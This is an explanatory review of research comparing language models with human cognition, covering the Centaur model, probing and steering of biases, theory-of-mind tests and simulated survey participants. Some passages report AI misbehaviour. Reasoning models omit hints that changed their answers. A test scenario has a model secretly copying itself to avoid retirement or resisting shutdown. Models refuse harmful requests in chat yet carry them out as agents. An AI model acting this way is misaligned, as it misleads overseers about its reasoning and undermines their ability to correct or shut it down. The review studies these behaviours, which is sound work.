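People and models also tended to fail on the same stories. People chose correctly 82.5% of the time on the stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% on those it got wrong. Arthur concludes that the models were reasoning about the problems, since a model that had memorised the answers would have made few errors. But people and models could also "fail" together because some official answers are doubtful. With two options, 47.8% is about what guessing would produce, so some of these stories may have no clearly better explanation. The stories also came from a collection whose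 makers had used an earlier language model to select difficult pairs of explanations, which may have increased the share of stories that are hard for any system.

AI and human effort also correlate in judgement tasks. *AI reasoning effort predicts human decision time in content moderation* (2025) reports this for choices about which of two social media posts is more likely to break a hate speech policy.

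Comparing several attempts at the same problem removes the differences in difficulty that drive most of these correlations. On the coloured-grid puzzles, people and reasoning models spend extra effort on the same puzzles, but they differ across attempts at a single puzzle. People's successful attempts last longer than their failed ones, while models write more when they fail. This is evidence that people and models decide when to continue in different ways, though they may still share other steps.

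### Looking inside the model

With an open model, researchers can examine the model's internal activity as it processes a question. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a property from that activity. If the probe works on new examples, the activity contains information about the property. In activation steering, researchers add or subtract a pattern of activity while the model runs and check whether its answers change.

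*CogBias* applied both methods to Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, open models from 2024. The probes had to distinguish two versions of a prompt. For the habit of choosing the first option, one version included advice that items listed first may deserve closer consideration, and the other included advice that order is not a reliable sign of quality. Across four families of bias, the probes identified the version correctly 97.8% of the time.

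This accuracy does not show that the probes found the biases. In an earlier attempt, only one version of each prompt contained advice, and the researchers realised that their probes were detecting whether a prompt contained advice. The revised versions share the same structure but give opposite advice, so a probe could still tell them apart by detecting which advice the model received, even if the model ignored it.

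Steering is a stronger test because it changes the model's behaviour. The researchers subtracted the average difference in activity between the two versions, which reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. But subtracting random patterns also reduced bias, and the learned patterns did only 1.6% better. Patterns learned from one family of bias worked about as well on the others. Steering Qwen against biases of judgement, such as anchoring, also lowered its scores on unrelated benchmarks by 19 percentage points. Much of the reduction in bias may therefore have come from disturbing the model generally rather than suppressing the cause of a particular bias.

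Even a precise result would not show whether people produce the bias in the same way. Researchers can find where a system stores an answer, and show that the answer affects what happens next, without learning how the system arrived at it. For example, a shop's till and a shopper's notebook may both contain the total of a bill, and altering either total would change what its reader expects the bill to be, even though the till added in binary and the shopper added in columns. Researchers would also need separate evidence about the steps that lead to the bias in people.

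Comparing the patterns directly does not solve this problem, because the units of two separately trained networks have no common order. The bias patterns in Llama and Qwen had an average similarity of 0.01, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction, but researchers should expect a figure near zero even if both networks follow the same procedure. Comparing a network with a brain presents the same obstacle.

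Interventions can reveal more about a procedure when researchers begin with a specific step that people are thought to use. If a model adds by carrying, then when it computes 162 + 275, some part of its activity should represent the 1 carried into the hundreds. Researchers could copy that activity into a run on 142 + 251, which needs no carry. If the answer rises by exactly 100, from 393 to 493, and copying other activity has no such effect, the model very probably has that step. Researchers can't copy a carried digit between human brains, so they have to test people with cruder interventions, such as making them repeat a word aloud while they work.

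### What people and models report about themselves

People often misidentify the causes of their own choices, so asking a system how it reached an answer may be an unreliable test, even though it seems the most direct one. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly all denied it.

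Reasoning models also leave out of their written reasoning what influenced their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omission.

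Both models date from early 2025, and the rates may not hold for later ones. The rates also depend on the task. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to solve a long problem unless it writes out intermediate results. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that written reasoning is a better guide to what a model is doing when the model needs that reasoning to complete the task.

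A model may need its reasoning text without using it as a person would. Arthur cites work in which models did better on some tasks after producing meaningless filler instead of reasoning, which suggests that the extra computation itself helped. TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM 'reasoning'* (2025) reports a similar warning from researchers about expressions such as "hmm" and "aha!" in models' reasoning. A person may say "aha!" on finding a solution, but a model may write it because the word often appears at that point in the text it learned from.

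Unfaithful reasoning is a smaller problem for the comparison of effort. When the cognitive scientist Yueqing Hu raised the problem, de Varda and colleagues replied that the length of reasoning can track the effort of thinking even if the reasoning is unfaithful. Someone who mutters nonsense while doing sums will still mutter for longer over a hard one than an easy one. But if the reasoning is unfaithful, its words are not evidence of which steps the effort went into.

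People and models both give false accounts of their choices, and this match in errors has the same range of possible causes as other matches. A model could be guessing at a plausible cause, as Nisbett and Wilson's participants seem to have done, or it could be reproducing the kinds of explanation that people write. In either case, a researcher can check the account by changing the supposed cause. Nisbett and Wilson could reject the shoppers' explanations because the stockings did not differ in quality, and Chen and colleagues knew that the hint mattered because they had also asked the questions without it.

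## Does a model that predicts human choices work as people do?

The models in these tests had learned mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a language model on the choices people make in psychology experiments. Their model, Centaur, predicts such choices better than the models psychologists have designed for particular tasks, so it is a good case for asking how much accurate prediction tells us about whether a model works as people do.

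### Training on ten million choices

Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101. This dataset contains written transcripts from 160 published experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making.

Each transcript covers one participant's whole session. In one experiment, the transcript gives the instructions for planting trees in two gardens, then describes each tree, the button the participant pressed and the points that followed. Centaur learned to predict every choice from all the text before it, including the same person's earlier choices. Binz and colleagues left Llama's own connections unchanged and trained a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

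They held out 10% of the participants for testing. Their measure, negative log-likelihood, is the average of −ln(*p*) over all the choices, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made. Lower is better. A model that predicted every choice with certainty would score 0, and one that guessed evenly between two options would score 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
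|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The cognitive models are small, explicit models of particular tasks, such as prospect theory for gambles. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. Its average score of 0.44 means that it typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, while the cognitive models assigned 57%.

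Part of this advantage may come from the way Binz and colleagues set up the comparison. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to each person separately. In this comparison, each cognitive model used the same settings for everyone, while Centaur could adjust to a new person by reading that person's earlier choices.

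Suppose, for example, that half of all people accept a certain kind of bet 90% of the time and the other half accept it 10% of the time. A theory that correctly describes how people weigh the bet, but has a single setting for everyone, will predict 50% and score 0.69. A model that infers each person's group from their first few choices will approach 0.33, even if it contains nothing about how people weigh bets.

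### New tasks and games played alone

The remaining rows of the table report tests of whether Centaur had learned more than the details of its training experiments. The familiar game is the two-step task, in which players choose between two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet the rest of the time. There the player picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. In the new version, magic carpets replace the spaceships. The reasoning problems came from a law school admission test, and Psych-101 contains no studies of logical reasoning.

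Centaur's success on these tests counts against simple memorisation. It is less informative about how Centaur reaches its predictions, because the carpet and spaceship games have the same structure, and anything that helped Centaur predict choices in one would help in the other. Binz and colleagues had fitted the cognitive model to data from a two-option game, which would explain why its score with three options, 0.98, was only a little better than the 1.10 that guessing would give.

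Predicting one choice at a time is easier than playing a whole game, because the model sees the person's actual earlier choices before each prediction. Binz and colleagues therefore also had Centaur play three games from its training data, continuing from its own choices instead of a person's. In the two-step task, some people return to a ship that led to treasure. Others plan, so if a ship reached a good planet by a rare route, they switch to the ship that usually goes there. Centaur's runs included both kinds of player and mixtures of the two, as the human data do.

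In another task, players predicted other players' moves in four economic games. People predicted well when the other player was human, but badly when it was an artificial agent whose choices statistically matched those of humans. Centaur showed the same contrast, with 64% accuracy for human players and 35% for artificial ones. Binz and colleagues present this as a check that Centaur fails to predict non-human behaviour. But Centaur's training data included other people's guesses in this task, so it could have reproduced the contrast by imitating them.

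### What the brain data add

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of 94 people playing the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a regression that predicted brain activity from the model's activity, then tested it on scans left out of the fitting. Centaur's activity predicted brain activity better than Llama's did at every layer they examined, although neither model had been trained on brain data.

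The predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand. Participants pressed the buttons with that hand, and Binz and colleagues suggest that Centaur did well there because it predicts choices well. A model can therefore get better at predicting brain activity by getting better at predicting button presses, however it arrives at those predictions. In a second comparison, with five people reading sentences, fine-tuning improved the predictions slightly when the researchers pooled all the layers, but not significantly in any single layer.

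They also found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicted how long people took to make it. In a statistical model, this uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% for the cognitive models. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object that the uncertainty is calculated from the same probabilities as the choice predictions. People tend to be slow when a choice could go either way, so any model that estimates those probabilities well should predict some of the variation in timing.

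### What Binz and colleagues claim

Binz and colleagues state that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". They describe it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind and leave turning it into such a theory to future research. They do not claim strong equivalence, which would require Centaur to follow the same procedure as people.

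*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier version of the Centaur paper presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition. The published claim is narrower about theory but still covers behaviour in any experiment that someone can write down, so a single experiment in which Centaur behaves unlike people is enough to refute it.

### Human limits that Centaur lacks

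Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues looked for such experiments. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news story in *Science*, that the team found Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven. They could also prompt it to respond with a reaction time of 1 millisecond, far faster than any person.

The digit result arises because the whole list stays in Centaur's input, so recalling it is closer to copying from a page than to remembering. The one-millisecond figure is presumably a number that the model wrote rather than its actual speed. Together, the results show that Centaur lacks two of the constraints that shape human performance, and that training on ten million human choices did not supply them. They do not show that Centaur predicts badly in ordinary experiments.

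In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue that the original tests were not severe enough to reveal such problems. They add that even a model that passed harder tests might explain nothing, because predicting choices successfully is not the same as explaining them.

Orr and colleagues develop this objection by arguing that a theory of the mind should rule some behaviour out. They contrast Centaur with Soar and ACT-R, two long-established models of the mind built from explicit components such as memories and rules. Every serious theory of this kind rules out people remembering long lists better than short ones, or recalling an event more easily as time passes. Centaur could learn either pattern from suitable data. A model that can fit human behaviour and its opposite equally well does not explain why people behave as they do.

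They also note that Centaur and the participants did not always take the same test. Some of the original experiments used pictures or timed displays, which Binz and colleagues converted into text. Binz and colleagues had not tested people on the text versions, so their comparison does not show whether people would make the same choices when reading a description of each trial.

### Does Centaur use a shortcut?

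People often repeat their previous choice or alternate between options, and a model can use these habits to predict choices without using information about the task. If a person presses the same button as last time on 80% of trials, a rule based only on this habit will score 0.50, which is better than the cognitive models' average of 0.56. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), Xie and Zhu argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that it outperformed cognitive models even when they removed the psychological task from its input. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when they removed the choice history.

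One of Binz and colleagues' own checks supports this. For two sets of experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between earlier and later rewards, they estimated the best possible score for a model that considers each problem separately. Centaur beat this estimated limit. They attribute this to patterns across trials. When they made Centaur predict each response independently, it only matched the cognitive models.

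At Zhejiang University, Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had captured human behaviour best. They made three changes:

- They removed the instructions but kept the trial-by-trial record.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J at every choice, whatever else the text contained.
- They removed everything except the sequence of choices.

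Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or misleading ones. When given only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues.

The choices-only result is the most damaging, because nothing in that text could reveal what the task was. The other two changes are harder to interpret. The record of the tree-planting task describes each tree and reports how many points it earned or would have earned, so a careful reader could work out the task without instructions. Centaur was trained to predict what participants do, and if a record shows a participant pressing different buttons after an order to press only J, an accurate model should predict that the participant will keep ignoring the order. Centaur's scores were also significantly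 worse after every change, so it does use some information about the task.

A shortcut based on earlier choices should fail when a model has to generate those choices itself. Namazova and colleagues tested this with two slot machines. One paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swapped after 50 trials. People usually switch machines several trials after such a change. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it chose the same machine until the end. Llama without Centaur's fine-tuning adapted more clearly, although it was worse at predicting individual choices. Both models had to predict choices made by a simple learning program rather than by people, but Centaur's failure to switch is still unlike human behaviour.

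Namazova and colleagues also repeated a game that Binz and colleagues had used, in which players make either one or six free choices between two slot machines. Exploring is more worthwhile with six choices because players can use what they learn in later choices. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people and earned a similar number of points, averaging 54.1 compared with people's 52.8. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left, or people's improvement over the six choices. Players can earn similar totals through different sequences of choices, but the two studies' findings about exploration are hard to reconcile.

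Their last test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Players must discover from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. People sometimes stick to the old rule or lose track of the correct one. Centaur made substantially more of both errors than people, and a model designed for the task came closer to the human pattern.

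### Can other models match its score?

Da Pelo and colleagues asked whether a good score requires anything resembling human thought. In their 2026 study, LAPITHS, they had Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 play the two-step task. None of these general-purpose models had trained on Psych-101, but each could consult a file describing the game's rewards. They scored between 0.54 and 0.58 at predicting human choices, where lower is better. That was close to the 0.51 that Binz and colleagues had reported for Centaur and better than the cognitive model's 0.61.

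For each trial, the general models' file listed which aliens would hand over treasure, information that no participant had. When Da Pelo and colleagues withheld the current outcomes, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing. The experiment therefore does not show that general models can rival Centaur with the same information, but it illustrates the authors' wider argument that a system can predict human choices by a method people could not have used. Here, looking up the winning option was enough to score almost as well as Centaur.

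The study's brain comparison has a similar weakness. The models wrote expected activity levels for 14 brain regions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's patterns had an average correlation of 0.93 with those in human scans. But the instructions included an example of such a pattern, and Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the match may come from copying it. Binz and colleagues had instead predicted how activity within each region varied from trial to trial, which is harder.

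LAPITHS also rates how closely Centaur's design follows theories of how people play the two-step task. Centaur met only one of four requirements, the ability to retain information between a choice and its outcome. It failed the requirements for limited memory, gradual learning from feedback and planning ahead. The judgement on limited memory is well supported, but those on learning and planning depend on what counts as having a mechanism. Centaur's connections stay fixed during a game, but its internal activity could carry an estimate that changes with each result. Da Pelo and colleagues did not look inside the model for such an estimate or for signs of planning.

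### The case for a purely predictive model

Centaur's developers did not respond to questions about Liu and Ding's results before Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Their original paper does answer the criticism that prediction explains nothing, with an example in which Centaur helped them improve an explanation.

In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, who differed in reliability and rated each product good or bad. Binz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to suggest how people decide. One of its suggestions was that they pick the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. A model based on this rule scored 181.7 on a measure that penalises poor predictions and extra settings, where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5, so people's choices had a predictable pattern that the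 rule missed.

Binz and colleagues then examined choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In these cases, people chose the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. Suppose the best and worst experts like product A, while everyone except the best expert likes product B. The rule picks B by three ratings to two, but some people pick A. The researchers replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the new model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

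This method, called scientific regret minimisation, doesn't require Centaur to work as people do. Centaur only has to show where people's choices can be predicted better than a theory predicts them. The resulting theory has a few parts, and researchers can test each one in new experiments. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) have since automated the procedure in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*. In a task of the same kind, where people choose between options with several attributes, it produced interpretable models that predicted people's choices about as well as the noise in those choices allows.

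A predictive model can also estimate how much of people's behaviour follows some pattern. If Centaur can predict choices that a theory treats as random, those choices are not random. But Centaur may predict better than the theory because it picks up on habits, such as pressing the same button again. Adding these habits to the theory would improve its predictions but not its explanation of the decision. Researchers can check this by testing whether Centaur still predicts better when it isn't shown earlier choices.

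Namazova and colleagues agree that a model need not explain behaviour to be useful. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without modelling how proteins fold, and a reliable simulator of participants could be useful in the same way. They object, however, that Centaur does not yet behave enough like people when it generates its own choices.

Larger datasets allow broader tests. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces Psych-201, a dataset of almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants, including studies of children and of different cultures. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) uses 18 experiments from Psych-201 to test newer models on tasks absent from their training. Such tests can show how widely a model's predictions hold, but like Centaur's original score, they measure only how well it predicts human choices.

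### From prediction to process

Two models that assign the same probabilities to people's choices get the same score, even if one plans and the other follows habits. A model with the right process can also score worse than one with the wrong process, as in the example of people who differ in how readily they accept a bet. Centaur's higher scores therefore show that the cognitive models miss regularities in people's choices, but not that Centaur's process is closer to the human one.

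Tests provide stronger evidence when different processes should lead to different behaviour. Centaur's mixture of planners and non-planners in the two-step task fits the human pattern, although it had seen that task in training. Its memory for digits, its failure to switch slot machines and its errors in card sorting do not match human behaviour. Together, these results make it unlikely that Centaur works as people do in general, but it could still share particular steps with them.

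Centaur is publicly available, so researchers can inspect its internal activity for those steps. A player who plans in the two-step task has to combine the value of each planet with the chance of reaching it. If the best alien on the blue planet pays out 60% of the time and the best on the red planet 20%, the ship that usually flies to blue offers a 48% chance of treasure (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%), and the other ship offers 32%. If Centaur plans this way, some part of its activity should represent the value of the blue planet. Changing that activity to represent 20% instead, while leaving the text Centaur reads the same, should then make it rate the two ships equally.

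## What do psychology experiments on language models measure?

Centaur's developers trained a model on psychology experiments. More often, researchers give a general-purpose language model an experiment or questionnaire designed for people. Some want to learn about the model, for example whether it can work out what a person believes. Others want to learn about people, and use the model as a stand-in because participants are slower and more expensive to recruit.

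The two uses need different evidence. A test of the model has to measure the ability the researchers name. When the model stands in for people, its answers only have to match what people would have answered, however it produces them.

### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers intend it to measure. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) explains that an extraversion questionnaire has construct validity only if people who score high also behave in a more extraverted way. Evidence that a test is valid for people doesn't automatically show that it is valid for a language model. Similarly, an eye chart that works for most people doesn't measure the eyesight of someone who has memorised the letters.

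The longest argument about validity concerns theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and feel. In the classic test, Sally leaves her sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. The participant has to say where Sally will look for it. To answer "on the table", a child must keep track of Sally's belief while knowing that it is false. Children begin to pass such tests at about age four.

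Michal Kosinski gave stories of this type to 11 language models. The best, GPT-4, solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) reports Kosinski's view that either the tests are valid and the models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists need to rethink the tests. Tomer Ullman replied that a test can be valid for people and still provide little evidence about a model that passes it.

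### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement over whether models have theory of mind to what researchers mean by "has". They may mean that a model gives the same answers as people, which is weak equivalence. They may mean that it also uses the same computations, which is closer to strong equivalence. Or they may mean, in addition, that those computations work like a theory, in which the reasoner has a model of how beliefs and desires cause actions and uses it to infer the belief behind an action. Psychologists don't agree that people reason this way. Some propose that people imagine what they would do themselves, or read mental states directly from visible cues.

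Hu and colleagues use the mirror test to show why matching answers are not enough. A researcher puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and holds up a mirror. Reaching for the forehead rather than the reflection counts as self-recognition. Suppose an engineer programs a robot to move its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the test, but this would not show that it recognises itself. Nor would it show that the test is useless for children, since nobody thinks that children pass by running such a program.

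Small changes to a story can show whether a language model reasons about it as people do. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 and several other models correctly answered that Sam would believe the bag contained chocolate. Ullman then made the bag transparent. Models that had passed the original test still answered that Sam would believe the label, although she could now see the popcorn. Their earlier correct answers may have depended on an association between labels and beliefs rather than on what Sam could see.

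A model can also answer correctly by using general knowledge about the world. Hu and colleagues describe a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model could correctly answer that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens. Swapping the two rooms would expose this shortcut, because the right answer would then be the bedroom.

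Failures are just as hard to interpret. A model that fails on the transparent bag may be unable to reason about beliefs, or it may not have connected transparency with seeing. Researchers had assumed that people would find the changed stories trivial, but James Strachan and colleagues found that people also did worse on them, though still significantly better than the models. Extra details can mislead readers. If a story mentions that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag, readers may wonder why it does and conclude that she can learn the contents only from the label. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the extra demands separately and comparing models with people's measured scores rather than an assumed perfect score.

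They also favour tests that keep the principle the same and change the situation. In a benchmark called AGENT, a model may learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge over a pit. The test scene instead has a barrier with a hole in it. A system that has learned how goals and effort shape actions should predict that the character will go through the hole, while one that has learned only about bridges has no basis for a prediction.

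GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2022 and 2023, so their successes and failures don't show how the models of 2026 reason about beliefs. The popcorn story is more useful as an example of how two explanations can fit the same set of answers.

### Test items in the training data

Training data contamination occurs when a model's training text includes the test. The Sally and Anne story appears in many papers and textbooks, usually with the answer, so a model can pass by recalling that answer. To reduce this risk, researchers can write new stories, as Lampinen and colleagues wrote new reasoning problems.

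New test items may not be enough if a company keeps updating the model. Hu and colleagues call this problem "training away", and illustrate it with a program that answers multiplication problems by looking them up in a table. Whenever it gets a problem wrong, it adds the right answer to the table. Its score rises with every round of testing, although it never learns to multiply. New problems would reveal this only until their answers were added to the table.

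Hu and colleagues raise this possibility for closed models, where outsiders can't see what data a company trained the model on or when it last changed the model. They recommend using open models that stay fixed, so other researchers can repeat a test on the same system.

### Sensitivity to wording

A test must also be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Reliability limits validity because, in classical test theory, a test's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. If a questionnaire's scores under two equivalent wordings correlate at 0.36, those scores can correlate with actual behaviour at no more than 0.6.

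Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young review evidence that irrelevant changes in wording can greatly alter a model's answers, and that larger models and written reasoning do not remove the problem. They point out that if a model answers that it would accept being shut down when a situation is described one way, but that it would resist when the description is reworded with the same meaning, at least one of those answers must be wrong as a prediction of what it would do.

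More recent models still show some of this sensitivity. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) had four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, rate a person's traits from a set of statements. Reversing the statements' order moved the ratings by an average of 0.04 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, depending on the model. These shifts are fairly small, and the models were rating other people rather than describing themselves.

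### Why questionnaire answers may not predict what an agent does

Even perfectly consistent answers might not predict behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a questionnaire in which a model reads that its company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and must then choose whether to do so. An agent in that position would instead receive chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, and a cheerful email about a new model. It would have to notice, without being told, that the email concerned it and that it had a choice to make. To copy itself, it would then have to take many ordinary steps, such as opening files and running commands.

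Giving a model a questionnaire differs from running it as an agent in what input it receives, what it can do, how long it interacts with its surroundings, and how the surrounding software organises its memory and planning. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out when they ran as agents. In another experiment, standard training on human preferences made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agent tasks.

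They describe this evidence as preliminary. It shows that a model's actions can differ from its answers, but not how often this happens. Their objection also applies only if the questionnaires are taken to measure what a model would do. A test in which a model judges invented dilemmas may still be a valid measure of how well it predicts people's moral judgements.

### Repeating human experiments with models

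Researchers who use models in place of human participants can check the models against past human experiments. They give the model the original materials, collect one set of answers for each simulated participant, and run the original statistical analysis on the results.

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) did this for 156 experiments from leading social science journals, using GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. It distinguished main effects from interactions. A main effect is a change in the average answer when the researchers change one thing, such as the wording of a message. An interaction occurs when the size of that change depends on something else, such as when the new wording persuades young people but not old ones.

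| Measure | Range across the three models |
|---|---|
| Main effects reproduced | 73% to 81% |
| Interactions reproduced | 46% to 63% |
| Effect size compared with people's | About 2 to 3 times as large |
| Significant effect found where the human study had found none | 68% to 83% |

The last row makes the first much less impressive. When people had shown no effect, the models found a significant one at about the same rate as they reproduced effects that people had shown. By Bayes' theorem, a significant result from such a model hardly changes the odds that people show the effect. Cui and colleagues note that the simulated data contain less noise, so some of these results may be real effects that the human studies missed, but it would be surprising if that explained most of them. The models also did significantly worse on studies of sensitive topics such as race, gender and ethics.

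Other replications show a similar gap between main effects and interactions. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports that, in tests of published findings on media effects, simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 27% of interactions. Larger models tend to do better. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used nine experiments on business operations. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 failed on six of them, while the 72-billion-parameter version reproduced seven.

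More capable models still get effect sizes wrong. Ye and colleagues applied Cui and colleagues' procedure to 15 studies, using three leading models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) and a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The four models got the direction of an effect right about 80% of the time. Ye and colleagues measured effect size by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.8 large, and the average errors of the three leading models ranged from 1.25 to 3.90.

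### Why the average can be right when the spread is wrong

An effect can look far too large even when a model gets both averages right. Suppose a message raises people's average support for a policy from 4.0 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The effect size *d* is 0.4 / 1.6, or 0.25. If the model's answers have the same averages but a standard deviation of only 0.4, *d* is 1. With 50 participants in each group, the human result would not be statistically significant, while the model's would be highly significant. Too little spread can therefore produce both the inflated effects and many of the false positives.

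Models' answers do vary much less than people's. *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026) summarises a comparison by Dalloul and Pfeifer of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with three surveys about inflation. The models' average forecast came within a percentage point of the human average. But between 44% and 70% of human respondents gave an answer more than three points from the most common one, and almost no simulated respondents did. In one of Ye and colleagues' comparisons, each leading model gave identical answers within each group, which makes *d* impossible to calculate because the formula divides by zero. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu had already named the problem in the title of their 2024 study of GPT-3.5, *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*.

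Models predict people's average response better than the spread of their responses partly because the average requires less information. Predicting which way a message will push people requires information about how a typical person reacts, which people write about a great deal. The spread depends on the many things that make people answer differently, such as their experiences, their mood and how carefully they read the question, and a short description of a participant leaves out nearly all of these.

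Training can also favour the most common answer. Suppose 60% of people choose option A and 40% choose B. A model that always answers A will correctly predict 60% of individual choices. A model that answers A at random 60% of the time will reproduce the group's 60/40 split but correctly predict only 52% of individual choices (0.6² + 0.4²). Any training that rewards single answers for being right or popular will therefore push a model towards always answering A.

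Ye and colleagues blame post-training for this reason. They also note that the smaller Qwen model had a lower average error (0.80) than the three leading models. That comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training, because the models also differ in size, data and many other respects.

Interactions are harder because a model has to get the effect right for each kind of person. In this invented example, half the participants are young and half are old, and the figures show how much a message changes their answers.

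| | Young | Old | Average effect | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.8 | 0 | +0.4 | 0.8 |
| Model that treats everyone alike | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Model that exaggerates the groups | +1.2 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 1.6 |

All three rows have the same average effect, so both models would pass a test of the average. Real models can exaggerate in this way. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and give some answers almost unanimously. A model can therefore show too much variation between groups and too little within them.

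Some failures to reproduce an interaction may be due to a flaw in the original study. In a study of 400 people, half young and half old, a main effect compares 200 people with 200 others. The interaction with age is the difference between the effect in the young and the effect in the old, each estimated by comparing only 100 people with 100 others. This doubles the margin of error, so measuring the interaction as precisely takes four times as many people. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, it takes 16 times as many to detect it as reliably, a figure that the statistician Andrew Gelman publicised in 2018. Few studies are that large, so some published interactions are probably due to chance, and a model that doesn't reproduce those is not making a mistake.

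### Can models replace participants?

The strongest evidence in favour comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, and the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers almost 120,000 participants. GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. They also correlated strongly with the results of studies not published before its training data ended, so contamination cannot explain its success.

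But GPT-4 overestimated the effects by a factor of about two, as the economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary. Someone choosing between two messages could use its ranking, but not its estimates of their effects. GPT-4 was also less accurate on a second set of 15 very large studies, though still about as accurate as expert forecasters.

A social scientist can often predict that a message will persuade people without being persuaded by it, and a model that predicts an experiment's result may be doing the same. This would help explain why models show effects that people don't. An experiment's materials often make its hypothesis easy to guess, and a model that infers the hypothesis and answers accordingly will confirm it whether or not it is true of people.

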